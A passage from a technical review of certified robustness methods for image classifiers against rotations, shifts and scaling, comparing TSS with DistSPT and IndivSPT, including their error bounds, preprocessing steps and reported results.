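Theorem 2 uses these links to cover a range S of parameters. The certifier chooses parameters α₁, …, α_N from S and transforms the original image with each. For each transformed image, it computes which changes δ provably leave the answer at c_A when the classifier smooths over ψ. The changes that do this for all N images form a set Δ*. If every α in S has a chosen α_i with δ_x(α, α_i) in Δ*, the answer is c_A throughout S.

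With difference images as links and Gaussian pixel noise as the smoothing, Δ* is the ordinary ℓ2 ball of Cohen and colleagues. This gives Corollary 2. Suppose that c_A wins at every sampled image, with vote bounds p_A^(i) and p_B^(i). Then the answer is c_A for every α in S if M_S < R, where

M_S = max over α in S of min over i of ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, α_i)‖₂

R = (σ/2) · min over i of (Φ⁻¹(p_A^(i)) − Φ⁻¹(p_B^(i)))

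Every rotated image must lie within the certified ℓ2 radius of a sampled one. An image rotated by 30° is much too far from the original for a pixel-noise certificate to cover, but it may be close to a sample at 29.9°. Since nobody can check every angle between the samples, TSS replaces M_S with an upper bound √M computed from a finer grid and a Lipschitz constant.

Unlike the strategy in the last section, TSS certifies rotation by smoothing with pixel noise instead of random angles. The attacker rotates the image once, and the classifier adds noise to the result without rotating it again, so no composition error arises.

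Li and colleagues nevertheless call M_S the "interpolation error". "Sampling error" is a better name, because the error would remain even if rotation were exact. An image at 5° would still differ from the same image at 0°.

The 5 × 5 image with the white pixel beside the centre shows the difference between sampling error and composition error. If the certifier samples 0° and 10°, the image farthest from both samples is at about 5°. Its distance from them is 0.12, which is the sampling error. With σ = 0.25, a vote of more than 69% at both samples is enough to cover this error. Rotating twice by 5° instead of once by 10° gives a composition error of 0.02.

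| | Composition error | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Images compared | one transformed twice, one transformed once by the summed parameter | two transformed once, by nearby parameters |
| Cause | interpolation, padding and rounding | gaps between the sampled parameters |
| Effect of denser sampling | none | shrinks |
| Smoothing in the certificate | over angles, then over pixel noise | over pixel noise only |
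| Bound | E | √M |

Adding a sample at 5° would roughly halve the sampling error but would not change the composition error. The two bounds are not interchangeable, so neither putting E into Corollary 2 nor using √M to correct a certificate that smooths over angles proves robustness.

### How much the second category excludes

Almost any transformation is differentially resolvable under Definition 3, because one image can always be turned into another of the same size by adding the difference between them. Li and colleagues note that this additive choice "lets us write any transformation" in the required form. Even replacing the photograph with frame number α of an unrelated film would qualify. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show that a transformation can be certified.

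The useful requirement is that M_S becomes small with a practical number of samples, and that a program can prove this with little computation. Li and colleagues come closer to it when they ask for pixel values that change continuously with the parameter, or with finitely many jumps. Isolated jumps do little harm if the samples are dense enough, because each image then has a nearby sample on its own side of the jump. But continuity alone doesn't determine how quickly the pixels can change between two samples, so someone still has to work that out.

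Hao and colleagues criticise TSS because each new transformation needs its own bound, and effects such as zoom blur or pixelation may have no convenient formula to start from. They instead train a neural network to imitate the transformation, designing it so that extra noise in its inner layers makes the imitation resolvable. This replaces the sampling error with the difference between the network's output and the real transformation. They bound this new error and conclude that its effect is negligible in practice. Korzh and colleagues object that the approach does not scale to large data sets.

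The distinction still saves computation, because a resolvable transformation needs only one set of votes on the original image, while TSS needs a separate set at every sampled angle for rotation. When an attacker combines transformations, the certifier can smooth over the resolvable ones and sample only the rest.

Suppose the attacker rotates an image and also shifts its brightness by up to b₀. Li and colleagues add random brightness with standard deviation σ_b to the pixel noise, and the condition becomes

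R > √(M_S² + σ²b₀²/σ_b²)

With σ = 0.5, b₀ = σ_b = 0.2 and a sampling error of 0.5, R has to exceed about 0.71. Sampling the brightness as well would take far more computation. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a brightness change of 0.2 has an ℓ2 length of about 78, so keeping every brightness level within 0.5 of a sample would take about 155 levels at each sampled angle, before allowing for the distance between angles.

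The same arithmetic limits TSS when several parameters fail the test. For rotations on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues give an example with 556 sampled angles, each needing up to 10,000 noisy copies. If scaling needed as many samples, a grid over both would contain about 309,000 images and might require three billion evaluations of the base classifier. Even that grid could be too coarse, because an image between grid points can differ from its nearest sample in both angle and size. Li and colleagues say they tested mainly single transformations and pairs, partly because of this growth and partly because longer combinations produce images that people can hardly recognise.

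## Preparing the images: masking, blurring and the choice of interpolation

Composition error and sampling error are both distances between images, so a certifier can reduce them by changing the images the classifier receives. This is necessary for ordinary photographs, because smoothing with pixel noise can't certify robustness to errors anywhere near the composition errors of about 76 observed on ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues black out the edges of each picture with a mask (vignetting) and blur the rest. Li and colleagues use a mask for rotation but no blur.

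### A disc for rotation

Rotating an image about its centre preserves each point's distance from the centre, so every pixel inside a centred disc takes its value from a source point that is also inside the disc. Li and colleagues keep the pixels whose distance from the centre is less than the smaller of c_W and c_H, and set all others to 0. For each pixel kept, the source point and its four neighbours lie within the image, so the padding never affects the result.

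The mask also replaces the black corners, or whatever else a program or camera puts there, before the picture reaches the network. Li and colleagues conclude that their certificate holds for any kind of padding. It still does not fully cover a tilted camera, which records the scene afresh instead of interpolating between existing pixels.

The argument has a small gap when two rotations are applied in a row, because a source point near the rim of the disc can have neighbours up to √2 pixels farther out, which may contain padding after the first rotation. Reducing the disc's radius by √2 pixels closes the gap. Otherwise, a composition error measured with black padding is strictly valid only for attackers who use black padding.

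### Shifts and scaling need a different mask

A shift moves the disc and scaling changes its radius, so both can bring outside content into it. For shifts, Fischer and colleagues use a rectangular mask instead. If the attacker can move the image by at most 4 pixels in each direction, a black margin 4 pixels wide is enough, because every remaining pixel then takes its value from inside the original. On a 32 × 32 image, this leaves 24 × 24 pixels, or 56% of the area.

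Smoothing over shifts needs a wider margin because the defender's random shift adds to the attacker's. In one MNIST experiment, the attacker could shift the digit by up to 2 pixels in each direction, and the random shifts had a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. About 99.9% of the random shifts stay within 5 pixels in a given direction. A margin of 7 pixels would cover both shifts but leave only a quarter of a 28 × 28 image. Photographs need the full margin, but handwritten digits can use a narrower one because they already have a black border.

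For scaling, Li and colleagues suggest blacking out everything that would fall outside the picture when it is shrunk to the smallest permitted scale. If that scale is 0.7, the mask keeps the middle 70% of the width and height, which is 49% of the area. Every remaining pixel then has a source point inside the image at every permitted scale, so the padding no longer matters and the jumps in pixel values that black padding causes disappear. Masking lowers accuracy on unaltered images because it leaves the network less of each picture to use.

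This mask allows for only one scaling. If the defender also rescales the image at random, the factors multiply, so scaling by 0.7 twice would leave 24% of the area.

Masking cannot prevent loss of detail. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, studied a transformation that rescales an image and then returns it to its original size. Unlike the scaling in TSS, this leaves no black frame. On CIFAR-10, the average error was too large to offset with pixel noise while keeping accuracy acceptable. They report that the problem persists on ImageNet, even though some of the remedies for rotation can be applied.

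### Blurring the interpolation error

In the earlier example of two half-pixel shifts, the error was (0.25, −0.5, 0.25). Neighbouring errors have opposite signs, so averaging them cancels most of the error.

A Gaussian blur does this averaging. It is a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual changes across the image and removes rapid ones. Fischer and colleagues use a 5 × 5 grid of weights that add up to 1. The weights come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 pixel for CIFAR-10 and 2 pixels for MNIST and ImageNet.

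When the blur has a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the weights along a row are about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. Blurring the error above with these weights reduces its ℓ2 length from 0.61 to 0.10. The blur also removes most fine texture from the image but preserves large shapes. Stripes that alternate at every pixel lose 98% of their contrast, while a wave 16 pixels long loses only 7%.

Blurring does little to reduce the error from content lost at the border. A missing corner produces a large patch of errors that mostly have the same sign, so averaging neighbouring pixels leaves them almost unchanged.

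### The effect of each step

Fischer and colleagues measured the largest composition error with and without each step, for attacks of up to 90° on MNIST and 30° on the other data sets. These are the largest errors in a sample of images and angles, so they are not yet proven bounds. The last column gives the largest ℓ2 radius that their usual pixel-noise settings could certify if every noisy copy received the same label.

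| Data set | Mask and blur | Blur only | Mask only | Neither | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.47 | 2.51 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 6.08 | 2.66 | 18.17 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 70.66 | 9.25 | 75.69 | 1.34 |

The radii follow from the formula for a unanimous vote. The noise levels are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.5, with 10,000, 15,000 and 2,500 noisy copies per random angle, respectively. The failure rate for each angle is 0.005 divided by the number of random angles, which is 200 for MNIST and 50 for the other two datasets.

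On both sets of photographs, the error is small enough only when the mask and the blur are used together. Blurring alone hardly helps on ImageNet, because most of the error comes from lost corners. Once the mask has removed that error, the blur reduces what remains tenfold. MNIST images have black corners, so nearly all of the reduction there comes from the blur.

Even with both steps, the margin on ImageNet is small. When Fischer and colleagues used an error bound of 1.35, they raised the noise level from 0.5 to 0.55. At 0.5, even a unanimous vote would have fallen just short of that bound. With the mask alone, an error of 9.25 would require a noise level of about 3.5, which is far too high for acceptable accuracy.

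The mask matters on MNIST if the defender receives an image that may already have been rotated, because the defender can't assume that the content that left the frame was black and has to allow for every possible value. The blur is just as important in this setting. Without it, the share of images certified fell from 81% to 11%.

### Keeping the guarantee valid

The smoothing theorem makes no assumptions about the classifier, so the mask and the blur can be part of it. Let P stand for both steps and b for the network. For every image z, the combined classifier returns the label b(P(z) + ε), where ε is the pixel noise. The distance that needs a bound is then

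‖P(T^I_β(T^I_γ(x))) − P(T^I_{β+γ}(x))‖₂

The program has to add the noise after P. If it added the noise before the blur, the blur would weaken both the noise and the error, and the benefit would be lost.

The same P has to be used when estimating the error and in every call to the classifier, whether for a prediction or a certificate. If E were estimated on prepared ImageNet photographs but the classifier were run on unprepared ones, the true error could be about 80 times the estimate. Fischer and colleagues also apply both steps during training, which the proof does not require but which affects accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way labelled 56% of test images correctly with the mask and 34% without it.

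The order of the mask and the blur also matters. Blurring first draws content from up to two pixels outside the disc into it. Masking first avoids this, but the blur then spreads the picture up to two pixels beyond the rim. Fischer and colleagues restrict the noise to the masked area during training. A certificate with the same restriction is sound only if the images being compared are identical outside that area, and a second mask after the blur ensures this.

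A certificate covers only rotations at the resolution used in the proof, because rotating the same photograph at a different resolution gives different pixel values. Fischer and colleagues resize ImageNet photographs so that the shorter side has 512 pixels before rotating them. Li and colleagues work with 224 × 224 crops.

### What the preparation costs

The disc mask removes 284 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and about 22% of a 224 × 224 image. A 3:2 photograph would lose nearly half its area.

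Fischer and colleagues measured how this preparation affects accuracy by testing their base networks with each combination of steps and no added noise. The two CIFAR-10 networks differ mainly in the amount of noise used in training. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes.

| Network | Neither | Blur only | Mask only | Mask and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
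| MNIST, shifts | 94% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, more noise in training | 34% | 36% | 56% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, less noise in training | 75% | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 77% | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| ImageNet | 38% | 32% | 38% | 32% |

The clearest losses are 6 points from the blur on ImageNet and 5 points from the mask on the second CIFAR-10 network. But each row gives results for a single network that was trained on prepared images. A network trained on complete, sharp images might do better on that kind of image, so the true losses may be larger than the table shows.

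For rotation, the main results give the base network's accuracy as the highest of the four values in its row. On ImageNet this is 38%, but the certified classifier uses both masking and blurring, so the relevant accuracy is 32%.

A mask can be harmful in other kinds of certification. DeepG (Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) is a deterministic verifier that computes linear bounds on the pixel values over a range of angles and passes them through the network. Fischer and colleagues added a mask to DeepG and counted how many of 100 images it could verify.

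| Network | Correct | Verified without mask | Verified with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98 | 86 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74 | 65 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained with mask | 78 | 63 | 23 |

On CIFAR-10 the mask halved the number of verified images, and retraining did not help. DeepG considers only one rotation, so it has no composition error for a mask to reduce. Adding a blur to DeepG would have taken substantial changes, so Fischer and colleagues tested blurring with interval analysis, the simpler technique on which DeepG builds, and found no effect.

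### Nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic

The interpolation method (the kernel) also affects the size of the error. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, each new pixel copies the old pixel closest to its source point. The image therefore changes only at angles where some source point crosses from one pixel's area into the next. Any range of angles produces finitely many different images, so a program can test them all, as it can with whole-pixel shifts.

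Pei and colleagues took this approach in 2017. According to Fischer and colleagues, it certified rotations of up to 2° in 714 seconds per ImageNet image. Larger ranges are difficult because they contain more crossings. A 224 × 224 image takes up to about 100,000 different forms between −2° and 2°, and more than a million between −30° and 30°. The resulting certificate also does not cover an attacker who uses smoother interpolation.

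Bilinear interpolation, the standard choice, gives a continuum of images, so they can no longer be enumerated. Bicubic interpolation, another common option in image software, combines 16 neighbouring pixels instead of four. Some of the weights are negative, so a new pixel value can fall outside the range of the original ones. Fischer and colleagues estimated the error bound that would hold for 99% of images with each method.

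| Data set | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 2.50 |

The choice between bilinear and bicubic interpolation hardly matters on MNIST, where the method certified 91 of 100 images with bilinear and 90 with bicubic for rotations up to 30°. On the other two data sets, Fischer and colleagues judged the bicubic errors too large to handle. On CIFAR-10, the bilinear error bound of 0.55 would cover only about 27% of images under bicubic interpolation.

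The attacker's software determines the interpolation kernel for the first rotation, so the defender can't avoid this problem by choosing bilinear interpolation. If the attacker may use bicubic interpolation, the error estimate must use it for that rotation, even if all the defender's rotations are bilinear.

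## Bounding the error statistically while smoothing over angles

After masking and blurring reduce the composition error, smoothing with pixel noise can make the classifier robust to what remains. Fischer and colleagues do this with DistSPT, a method that smooths twice. An inner classifier adds pixel noise to an image so that a change of length E or less does not alter its label. An outer classifier rotates the image by many random angles and returns the label the inner classifier gives most often.

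### The two layers

Let b be the base network, and suppose for now that no composition error of the image x is longer than E. The inner classifier h is the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues, built from b with pixel noise of standard deviation σ_δ. The outer classifier g smooths h over angles, with a standard deviation σ_γ in degrees:

g(x) = the class c for which P(h(T^I_β(x)) = c) is largest, with β ~ N(0, σ_γ²)

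The mask and the blur come after each rotation and before the pixel noise. Certifying an image takes five steps:

1. Guess the winning class c_A from a small batch of rotated copies.
2. Rotate x once by each of n_γ fresh random angles.
3. Run the pixel-noise certification on every rotated copy, using n_δ noisy versions of it. This gives a label and an ℓ2 radius.
4. Count the rotated copies that have the label c_A and a radius of at least E. Abstentions and smaller radii count as wrong answers.
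5. Convert the count into a lower bound p_A, and p_A into a certified angle r_γ.

Step 4 requires the inner radius to reach E. On MNIST, E is 0.45 and σ_δ is 0.25, so Φ⁻¹(p) must be at least 0.45/0.25 = 1.8. This means p, the lower bound on the inner majority, must be at least 96.4%. A rotated digit that the network labels correctly in only 95% of its noisy versions therefore adds nothing to the outer count.

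### Why the composition identity holds again

If an attacker rotates x by γ, the outer classifier votes on the images T^I_β(T^I_γ(x)). Each of them differs from the singly rotated image T^I_{β+γ}(x) by the composition error, which has length at most E. If h has a certified radius larger than E at the singly rotated image, both images get the same label:

h(T^I_β(T^I_γ(x))) = h(T^I_{β+γ}(x))

Fischer and colleagues call this interpolation invariance. The pixels still differ, but the smoothing theorem uses only the labels, so equal labels are enough.

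The rest follows the proof for composable transformations. Let F(z) be the label that h gives to x rotated once by z, or "no vote" if the inner radius is below E. F is a fixed function of one number, as the proof requires. If c_A gets a share p_A of the votes at x, its share at x rotated by γ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |γ|/σ_γ), which is above one half for every |γ| < σ_γΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Step 4 counts small radii as wrong answers because of the "no vote" rule. The inner classifier may be fragile at some angles, where a double rotation could get a different label from a single one. The proof counts all of those angles as votes against c_A, and the certificate holds if c_A still has enough of the vote.

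The original proof reaches the same result slightly differently. It applies the theorem to ideal rotations, which do compose, and treats interpolation as the first step of the classifier. It then uses interpolation invariance to replace the ideal rotations with ones a program can carry out.

### Allowing for rare large errors

The assumption that E covers every composition error is too strong in practice. The random angle β can take any value, and finding a tight bound for all β and γ would take too much computation. DistSPT instead allows E to fail for a small share ρ_E of the defender's random angles:

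P(‖ε(β, γ, x)‖₂ ≤ E) ≥ 1 − ρ_E for every attack angle γ in Γ

where the probability is over β. The second part of Theorem 3.2 covers this case by subtracting ρ_E from p_A and adding it to p_B. If p_B is 1 − p_A, the two adjustments combine into one formula:

r_γ = σ_γΦ⁻¹(p_A − ρ_E)

This deduction is slightly stricter than necessary. Composition errors disturb the votes at the attacked image, not at x, so it would be enough for c_A's share at the attacked image to exceed one half by ρ_E. This gives the radius σ_γ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(½ + ρ_E)), which is never smaller than the published one because Φ⁻¹ grows faster the further p is above one half.

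The MNIST results show how the numbers combine. There σ_γ is 30°, ρ_E is 0.001, and the outer count has a failure rate of 0.004. If all 200 rotated copies count towards c_A, then

- the lower bound on p_A is 0.004^(1/200) = 0.9728
- subtracting ρ_E leaves 0.9718
- Φ⁻¹(0.9718) is 1.907, and multiplying by 30° gives 57.2°

The reported median is 57.22°, which is the largest angle that can be certified with 200 votes, so at least half of the certificates reach that maximum. The maximum would be 57.7° without the deduction for ρ_E and 57.6° with the less strict deduction.

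The number of random angles therefore limits the MNIST radius more than the network does. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the ceiling would be 74.5°, but certification would take five times as much computation. ρ_E also limits the radius, however many angles are sampled. Since p_A cannot exceed 1, the radius stays below σ_γΦ⁻¹(0.999), or about 93°.

The failure rate of 0.004 is part of a total of 0.01, which gives each certificate an overall confidence of 99%. The inner certificates for one image share another 0.005, and the remaining 0.001 covers the statistical test of E.

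### Covering every attack angle with interval analysis

Choosing E requires knowing how large the composition error can become as the attacker's angle γ varies over Γ. Checking a grid of angles could miss the worst one, so Fischer and colleagues use interval analysis, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The range of γ gives a range for each source point, which gives a range for each pixel after the attacker's rotation. The program then does the same for the defender's rotation by β and for the single rotation by β + γ. Subtracting the two results gives the largest possible difference at each pixel, and the square root of the sum of the squared differences bounds ‖ε‖₂.

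The interpolation error for a shift along one row can be calculated by hand. Suppose the attacker shifts (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) to the right by γ, between 0 and 0.5 pixels, and the defender shifts the result by another 0.5. The two shifts give (0, 0, 0.5 − 0.5γ, 0.5, 0.5γ), and a single shift by γ + 0.5 gives (0, 0, 0.5 − γ, 0.5 + γ, 0). The difference has length 1.22γ, so the true maximum error is 0.61, at γ = 0.5.

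Interval analysis gives a higher figure. The table shows the ranges of the last three values (the first two are always 0).

| | Third value | Fourth value | Fifth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted twice | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Shifted once | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 |
| Largest difference | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The resulting bound of 0.94 is valid but too high, because the calculation ignores that both rows come from the same γ. The difference of 0.75 is between a value of 0.25 in the first row and a value of 1 in the second, and no single γ produces both.

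Splitting Γ into smaller ranges and taking the largest of the separate bounds reduces this problem. The bound in the example falls to 0.77 with two ranges, 0.64 with ten, and 0.615 with a hundred. Each additional range requires another pass over the image, and the program repeats this work for every sampled β and every image.

This required too much computation on ImageNet, so Fischer and colleagues instead took the largest error over 10 random attack angles. They state that the resulting certificates formally hold only against random attacks. An attacker who searches for the worst angle may find one at which the error is larger than E. Fischer and colleagues also report that the full interval method gave similar values, which makes a much larger error unlikely but does not rule it out. Therefore, none of the ImageNet or Restricted ImageNet results below proves robustness against an attacker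 who chooses the angle.

### Testing the bound on sampled images

Fischer and colleagues first chose a candidate value for E. They sampled 1,000 training images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 700,000 from ImageNet, drew random angles β, and set E somewhat above the largest error bound they recorded. A larger E covers more images but makes the inner certificate harder to obtain.

The second step measures how often the chosen E is valid. For images x drawn from a distribution D, define

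q_E = P_x( P_β( max over γ in Γ of ‖ε(β, γ, x)‖₂ ≤ E ) ≥ 1 − ρ_E )

The inner probability is the share of the defender's angles for which no attack angle raises the error above E. An image passes if this share is at least 1 − ρ_E, and q_E is the proportion of images that pass. This condition is slightly stronger than the theorem requires, since the set of bad β could differ for each γ.

Neither probability is known exactly, so both are bounded from sample counts using the Clopper-Pearson method. Fischer and colleagues used 8,000 random angles for each of 1,000 images. With ρ_E = 0.001 and a failure rate of 0.001 per image, the lower bound can't reach 0.999 with fewer than 6,905 angles. With 8,000, a single error above E makes the image fail.

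The limit on failed images is nearly as strict. Showing that q_E is at least 0.99 with confidence 0.999 requires that at most one of the 1,000 images fail, before any allowance for mistakes in the tests of individual images. The bilinear error bounds in the last section, such as 1.35 on ImageNet, are the ones that reached q_E = 0.99.

q_E depends on how the images are prepared and interpolated. It also depends on Γ and σ_γ, because a wider spread of random angles changes which double rotations occur. Changing Γ or σ_γ means testing E again.

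### A guarantee for a distribution and a guarantee for an image

DistSPT has two versions, which differ in the images used to establish E. The distributional version, DistSPT^D, tests E once on a sample from D and then uses it for every image. For an image drawn at random from D, the bound E is valid with probability at least q_E, and if it is valid, the certificate holds with its stated confidence. The certificate does not show whether E is valid for a particular image.

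Certified accuracy therefore has to be read together with q_E. On MNIST, certified accuracy is 89% and at most 1% of images have an invalid bound, so at least 88% are classified correctly and have a valid bound, apart from sampling error. On ImageNet with E = 1.35, only 16% of images have certificates. If all the images with invalid bounds were among them, about one certificate in sixteen would depend on an invalid bound.

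An experiment that varied the volume of speech recordings shows how much a low q_E can matter. The certified accuracy for changes of up to 1 decibel was 92%, but the error bound held for only about 75% of recordings. In the worst case, a quarter of all recordings would have certificates without a valid bound.

A reviewer of the NeurIPS paper by Fischer and colleagues objected that the guarantee has to hold over an entire unknown distribution and seemed laborious to compute. Sampling solves part of this problem because the Clopper-Pearson bound holds whatever the shape of D, provided that later images also come from D. Sharper photographs from a new camera would have larger interpolation errors, and q_E would not apply to them.

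The version for a single image, DistSPT^x, tests E on the test image x itself, so q_E is defined without the outer probability and only the angles β are random. With 99% confidence, g gives the same label to x and to x rotated once by any γ in Γ with |γ| < r_γ. This guarantee applies only to this x and requires no assumption about other images.

This version has to run the interval analysis for every image at test time, but E then has to fit only that image. For an image with little fine detail, E can be smaller than the bound needed for the whole data set. The networks for this version could therefore use less pixel noise. For CIFAR-10, the training noise was 0.12 instead of 0.25, and the base network's accuracy on prepared images was 14 points higher.

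Both versions start from the unrotated image x. The outer classifier g can run on an image an attacker has already rotated, but computing a certificate from that image requires a different bound, which IndivSPT provides.

### Results for rotation

The table gives the distributional version's results, corrected for an error in the first published numbers. Certified accuracy counts correctly classified images with any positive certified angle. The attacker's range was ±90° on MNIST and ±30° elsewhere.

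| Data set | E | Random angles × noisy copies | Certified accuracy | Radius, 25th percentile | Radius, median | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 200 × 10,000 | 89% | 53.0° | 57.2° | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 50 × 15,000 | 31% | 24.8° | 30° | 90 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 200 × 15,000 | 32% | 30° | 30° | 351 s |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 50 × 2,500 | 74% | 30° | 30° | 101 s |
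| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 50 × 2,500 | 64% | 30° | 30° | 100 s |
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 50 × 2,500 | 30% | 14.5° | 24.3° | 100 s |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 50 × 2,500 | 23% | 12.4° | 21.5° | 101 s |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 50 × 2,500 | 16% | 10.5° | 21.5° | 100 s |

A radius of exactly 30° means that the formula gave a larger angle and the experimenters reduced it to the limit of the attacker's range. They had to because they had tested E only for attack angles within that range.

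The percentiles leave out images without a certificate, so the ImageNet figures are weaker than they look. The 25th percentile on ImageNet is 14.5°, but only 30% of images have a certificate. If the percentiles describe the correctly classified images, between a quarter and a half of that 30% have certificates for the full ±30°, which is roughly 8% to 15% of all images. On Restricted ImageNet with E = 1.20, the same reasoning gives at least 55% of all images.

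On ImageNet, certified accuracy falls from 30% at E = 0.95 to 16% at E = 1.35. The inner majority has to be at least 97.1% at E = 0.95 and 99.2% at 1.20. At 1.35 it has to be 99.3%, even with the pixel noise raised to 0.55. A smaller bound cannot be valid for more images than a larger one, so the higher accuracy comes with a guarantee that is at best equally strong.

Certified accuracy is more than twice as high on Restricted ImageNet, which uses the same error bounds and image size as ImageNet but has only ten classes. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the base network's robustness and quality, rather than image size, limit the method.

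Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more pixel noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. An error of 0.55 requires noise that a 32 × 32 photograph can barely tolerate, and on CIFAR-10 the base network's accuracy is 56%, while certified accuracy is about 31%.

Using 200 random angles instead of 50 on CIFAR-10 hardly changed the certified accuracy but raised the 25th percentile of the certified radius from 24.8° to 30°. With 50 angles, even a unanimous vote certifies no more than 37.5°, and a radius of 30° requires at least 49 of the 50 votes. With 200 angles, about 91% of the votes are enough for 30°. The ImageNet median radii of 24.3° and 21.5° match the formula's values for 47 and 46 votes out of 50.

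### The cost of two layers

The numbers of samples multiply, so certifying one MNIST digit takes 200 × 10,000, or two million, evaluations of the base network, plus a small number for the initial guesses. The larger CIFAR-10 setting takes three million. ImageNet takes 125,000, close to the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used to certify a photograph against pixel changes alone.

The low number of copies on ImageNet keeps the largest possible inner radius only slightly above an E of 1.20. More copies would allow a few more dissenting labels, but the computation time would grow in proportion. Another reviewer of the paper by Fischer and colleagues listed the number of samples at inference and the high interpolation errors on CIFAR-10 among its weaknesses.

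The method also requires training the base networks, but only once. They were trained on randomly rotated images with pixel noise and adversarial changes, because an ordinary network would rarely reach the inner majorities that the method needs. Training on ImageNet took about 2.5 hours per pass over the data on six graphics cards, or more than nine days for all 90 passes.

### Shifts on MNIST

The construction also works for shifts, where β and γ each have a horizontal and a vertical part. On MNIST, the single-image version was tested against an attacker who could move the digit by up to 2 pixels in each direction. It smoothed over 200 random shifts with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. For each digit, the program refined the interval bounds until the largest error fell below 0.55 or two minutes had passed. It then set E to 0.02 above the largest error in a first batch of 100. The average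 E was 0.56.

| Certified length of the shift | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| any positive length | 89% |
| 1 pixel | 86% |
| √2 pixels | 85% |
| 2 pixels | 82% |

The radius is the straight-line length of the shift, so the figure for √2 covers every shift of up to one pixel horizontally and vertically, except for the exact corners. The figure for 2 does not cover the attacker's whole square, because a shift of 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically has a length of 2.83.

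For a 28 × 28 greyscale digit, the interval analysis took 62 seconds on average, and the smoothing took 19. Establishing a valid E took about three times as long as all the network evaluations that used it.

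## Certifying an image that may already have been rotated

A deployed classifier usually receives an image with no record of whether it has been rotated. An attacker may have rotated the original x by some angle γ in Γ to produce x′ = T^I_γ(x). The system has only x′ and must show that x would have got the same label. IndivSPT, the last of the three methods by Fischer and colleagues, works out which originals could have produced x′ and bounds the composition error over all of them.

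### Guarantees for a test set and for a single input

A distributional guarantee is a score computed in advance on a test set and expected to hold on average for new images from the same source. On MNIST, for example, DistSPT has a certified accuracy of 85% for rotations up to 30°. For roughly 85% of new digits, no rotation in that range should cause a wrong answer, but the score does not identify which ones. An individual guarantee is a certificate the system computes for the input it has just received.

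A distributional guarantee is enough for comparing two networks or deciding whether to release one. A system needs individual guarantees if it acts on each answer, for instance by accepting certified inputs automatically and sending the rest to a person. Fischer and colleagues warn that regulators who misunderstand which property a method certifies might mistakenly approve a model for safety-critical use.

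An individual certificate can't replace a test-set score, because it doesn't show that the label is correct. Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier that always returns the same class would get a certificate for every input. Since the true class is unknown in deployment, they argue that a system can reliably act only on a missing certificate. They would also restrict access to certificates, because attackers can use them to guide a search for adversarial examples.

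| Method | Score on a test set | Certificate for a received image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepG | yes | no |
| TSS | yes | no |
| DistSPT, E tested on each image | yes | no |
| DistSPT, E tested on a sample | yes, with probability q_E | yes, with probability q_E |
| IndivSPT | yes, with looser bounds | yes |

The methods in the first three rows need the unrotated image. Li and colleagues look for parameters α at which x and φ(x, α) get the same label, and they compute their samples from x. Running such a method on x′ would cover further rotations of x′, which generally do not include x. For this reason, Fischer and colleagues called TSS inapplicable as a defence in their NeurIPS version. In their 2021 correction, they put it in the same class as their single-image version of DistSPT. A classifier certified this way can still label new images, but the only evidence for those labels is its test-set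 score.

### From the votes at x′ to the label of x

IndivSPT keeps the two layers of DistSPT but takes the outer vote on x′. As before, F(z) is the label that the inner classifier h gives to x rotated once by z. Computing F directly requires x. But if the composition error is at most E and h has a certified radius larger than E at T^I_β(x′), then interpolation invariance holds and h gives that image the label F(β + γ).

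The votes at x′ therefore weight F by a bell curve centred on γ instead of 0, and the overlap argument works in either direction. Suppose that c_A gets at least a share p_A of the votes at x′, and that the error exceeds E for at most a share ρ_E of the random angles β. Then x also gets the label c_A if

|γ| < σ_γΦ⁻¹(p_A − ρ_E)

Since γ is unknown, this radius has to exceed the largest angle in Γ. The system must deduct the full ρ_E here because the errors affect the votes it counts.

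The remaining step is to find E without knowing x. The error is the difference between T^I_β(x′), which the program can compute exactly, and T^I_{β+γ}(x), which depends on the unknown x and γ. IndivSPT replaces x with the set of all images that some rotation in Γ could have turned into x′. It then bounds the distance from T^I_β(x′) to T^I_{β+γ}(z) for every z in this set and every γ in Γ.

### Narrowing down one pixel

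The program does not list the possible originals. For each pixel and colour channel, it computes the lowest and highest value that the original could have had. For a given source pixel p, this takes four steps:

1. For each pixel of x′, find a box that contains every point it could have come from, given the range of angles.
2. Take each interpolation cell (the square between four neighbouring pixels) that overlaps the box and has p at a corner. Invert the bilinear formula there to get an interval for p.
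3. Join the intervals from the different cells into the smallest interval that contains them all, because the source point could be in any of these cells.
4. Intersect the results from all pixels of x′ with each other and with [0, 1], because the true value has to satisfy every condition.

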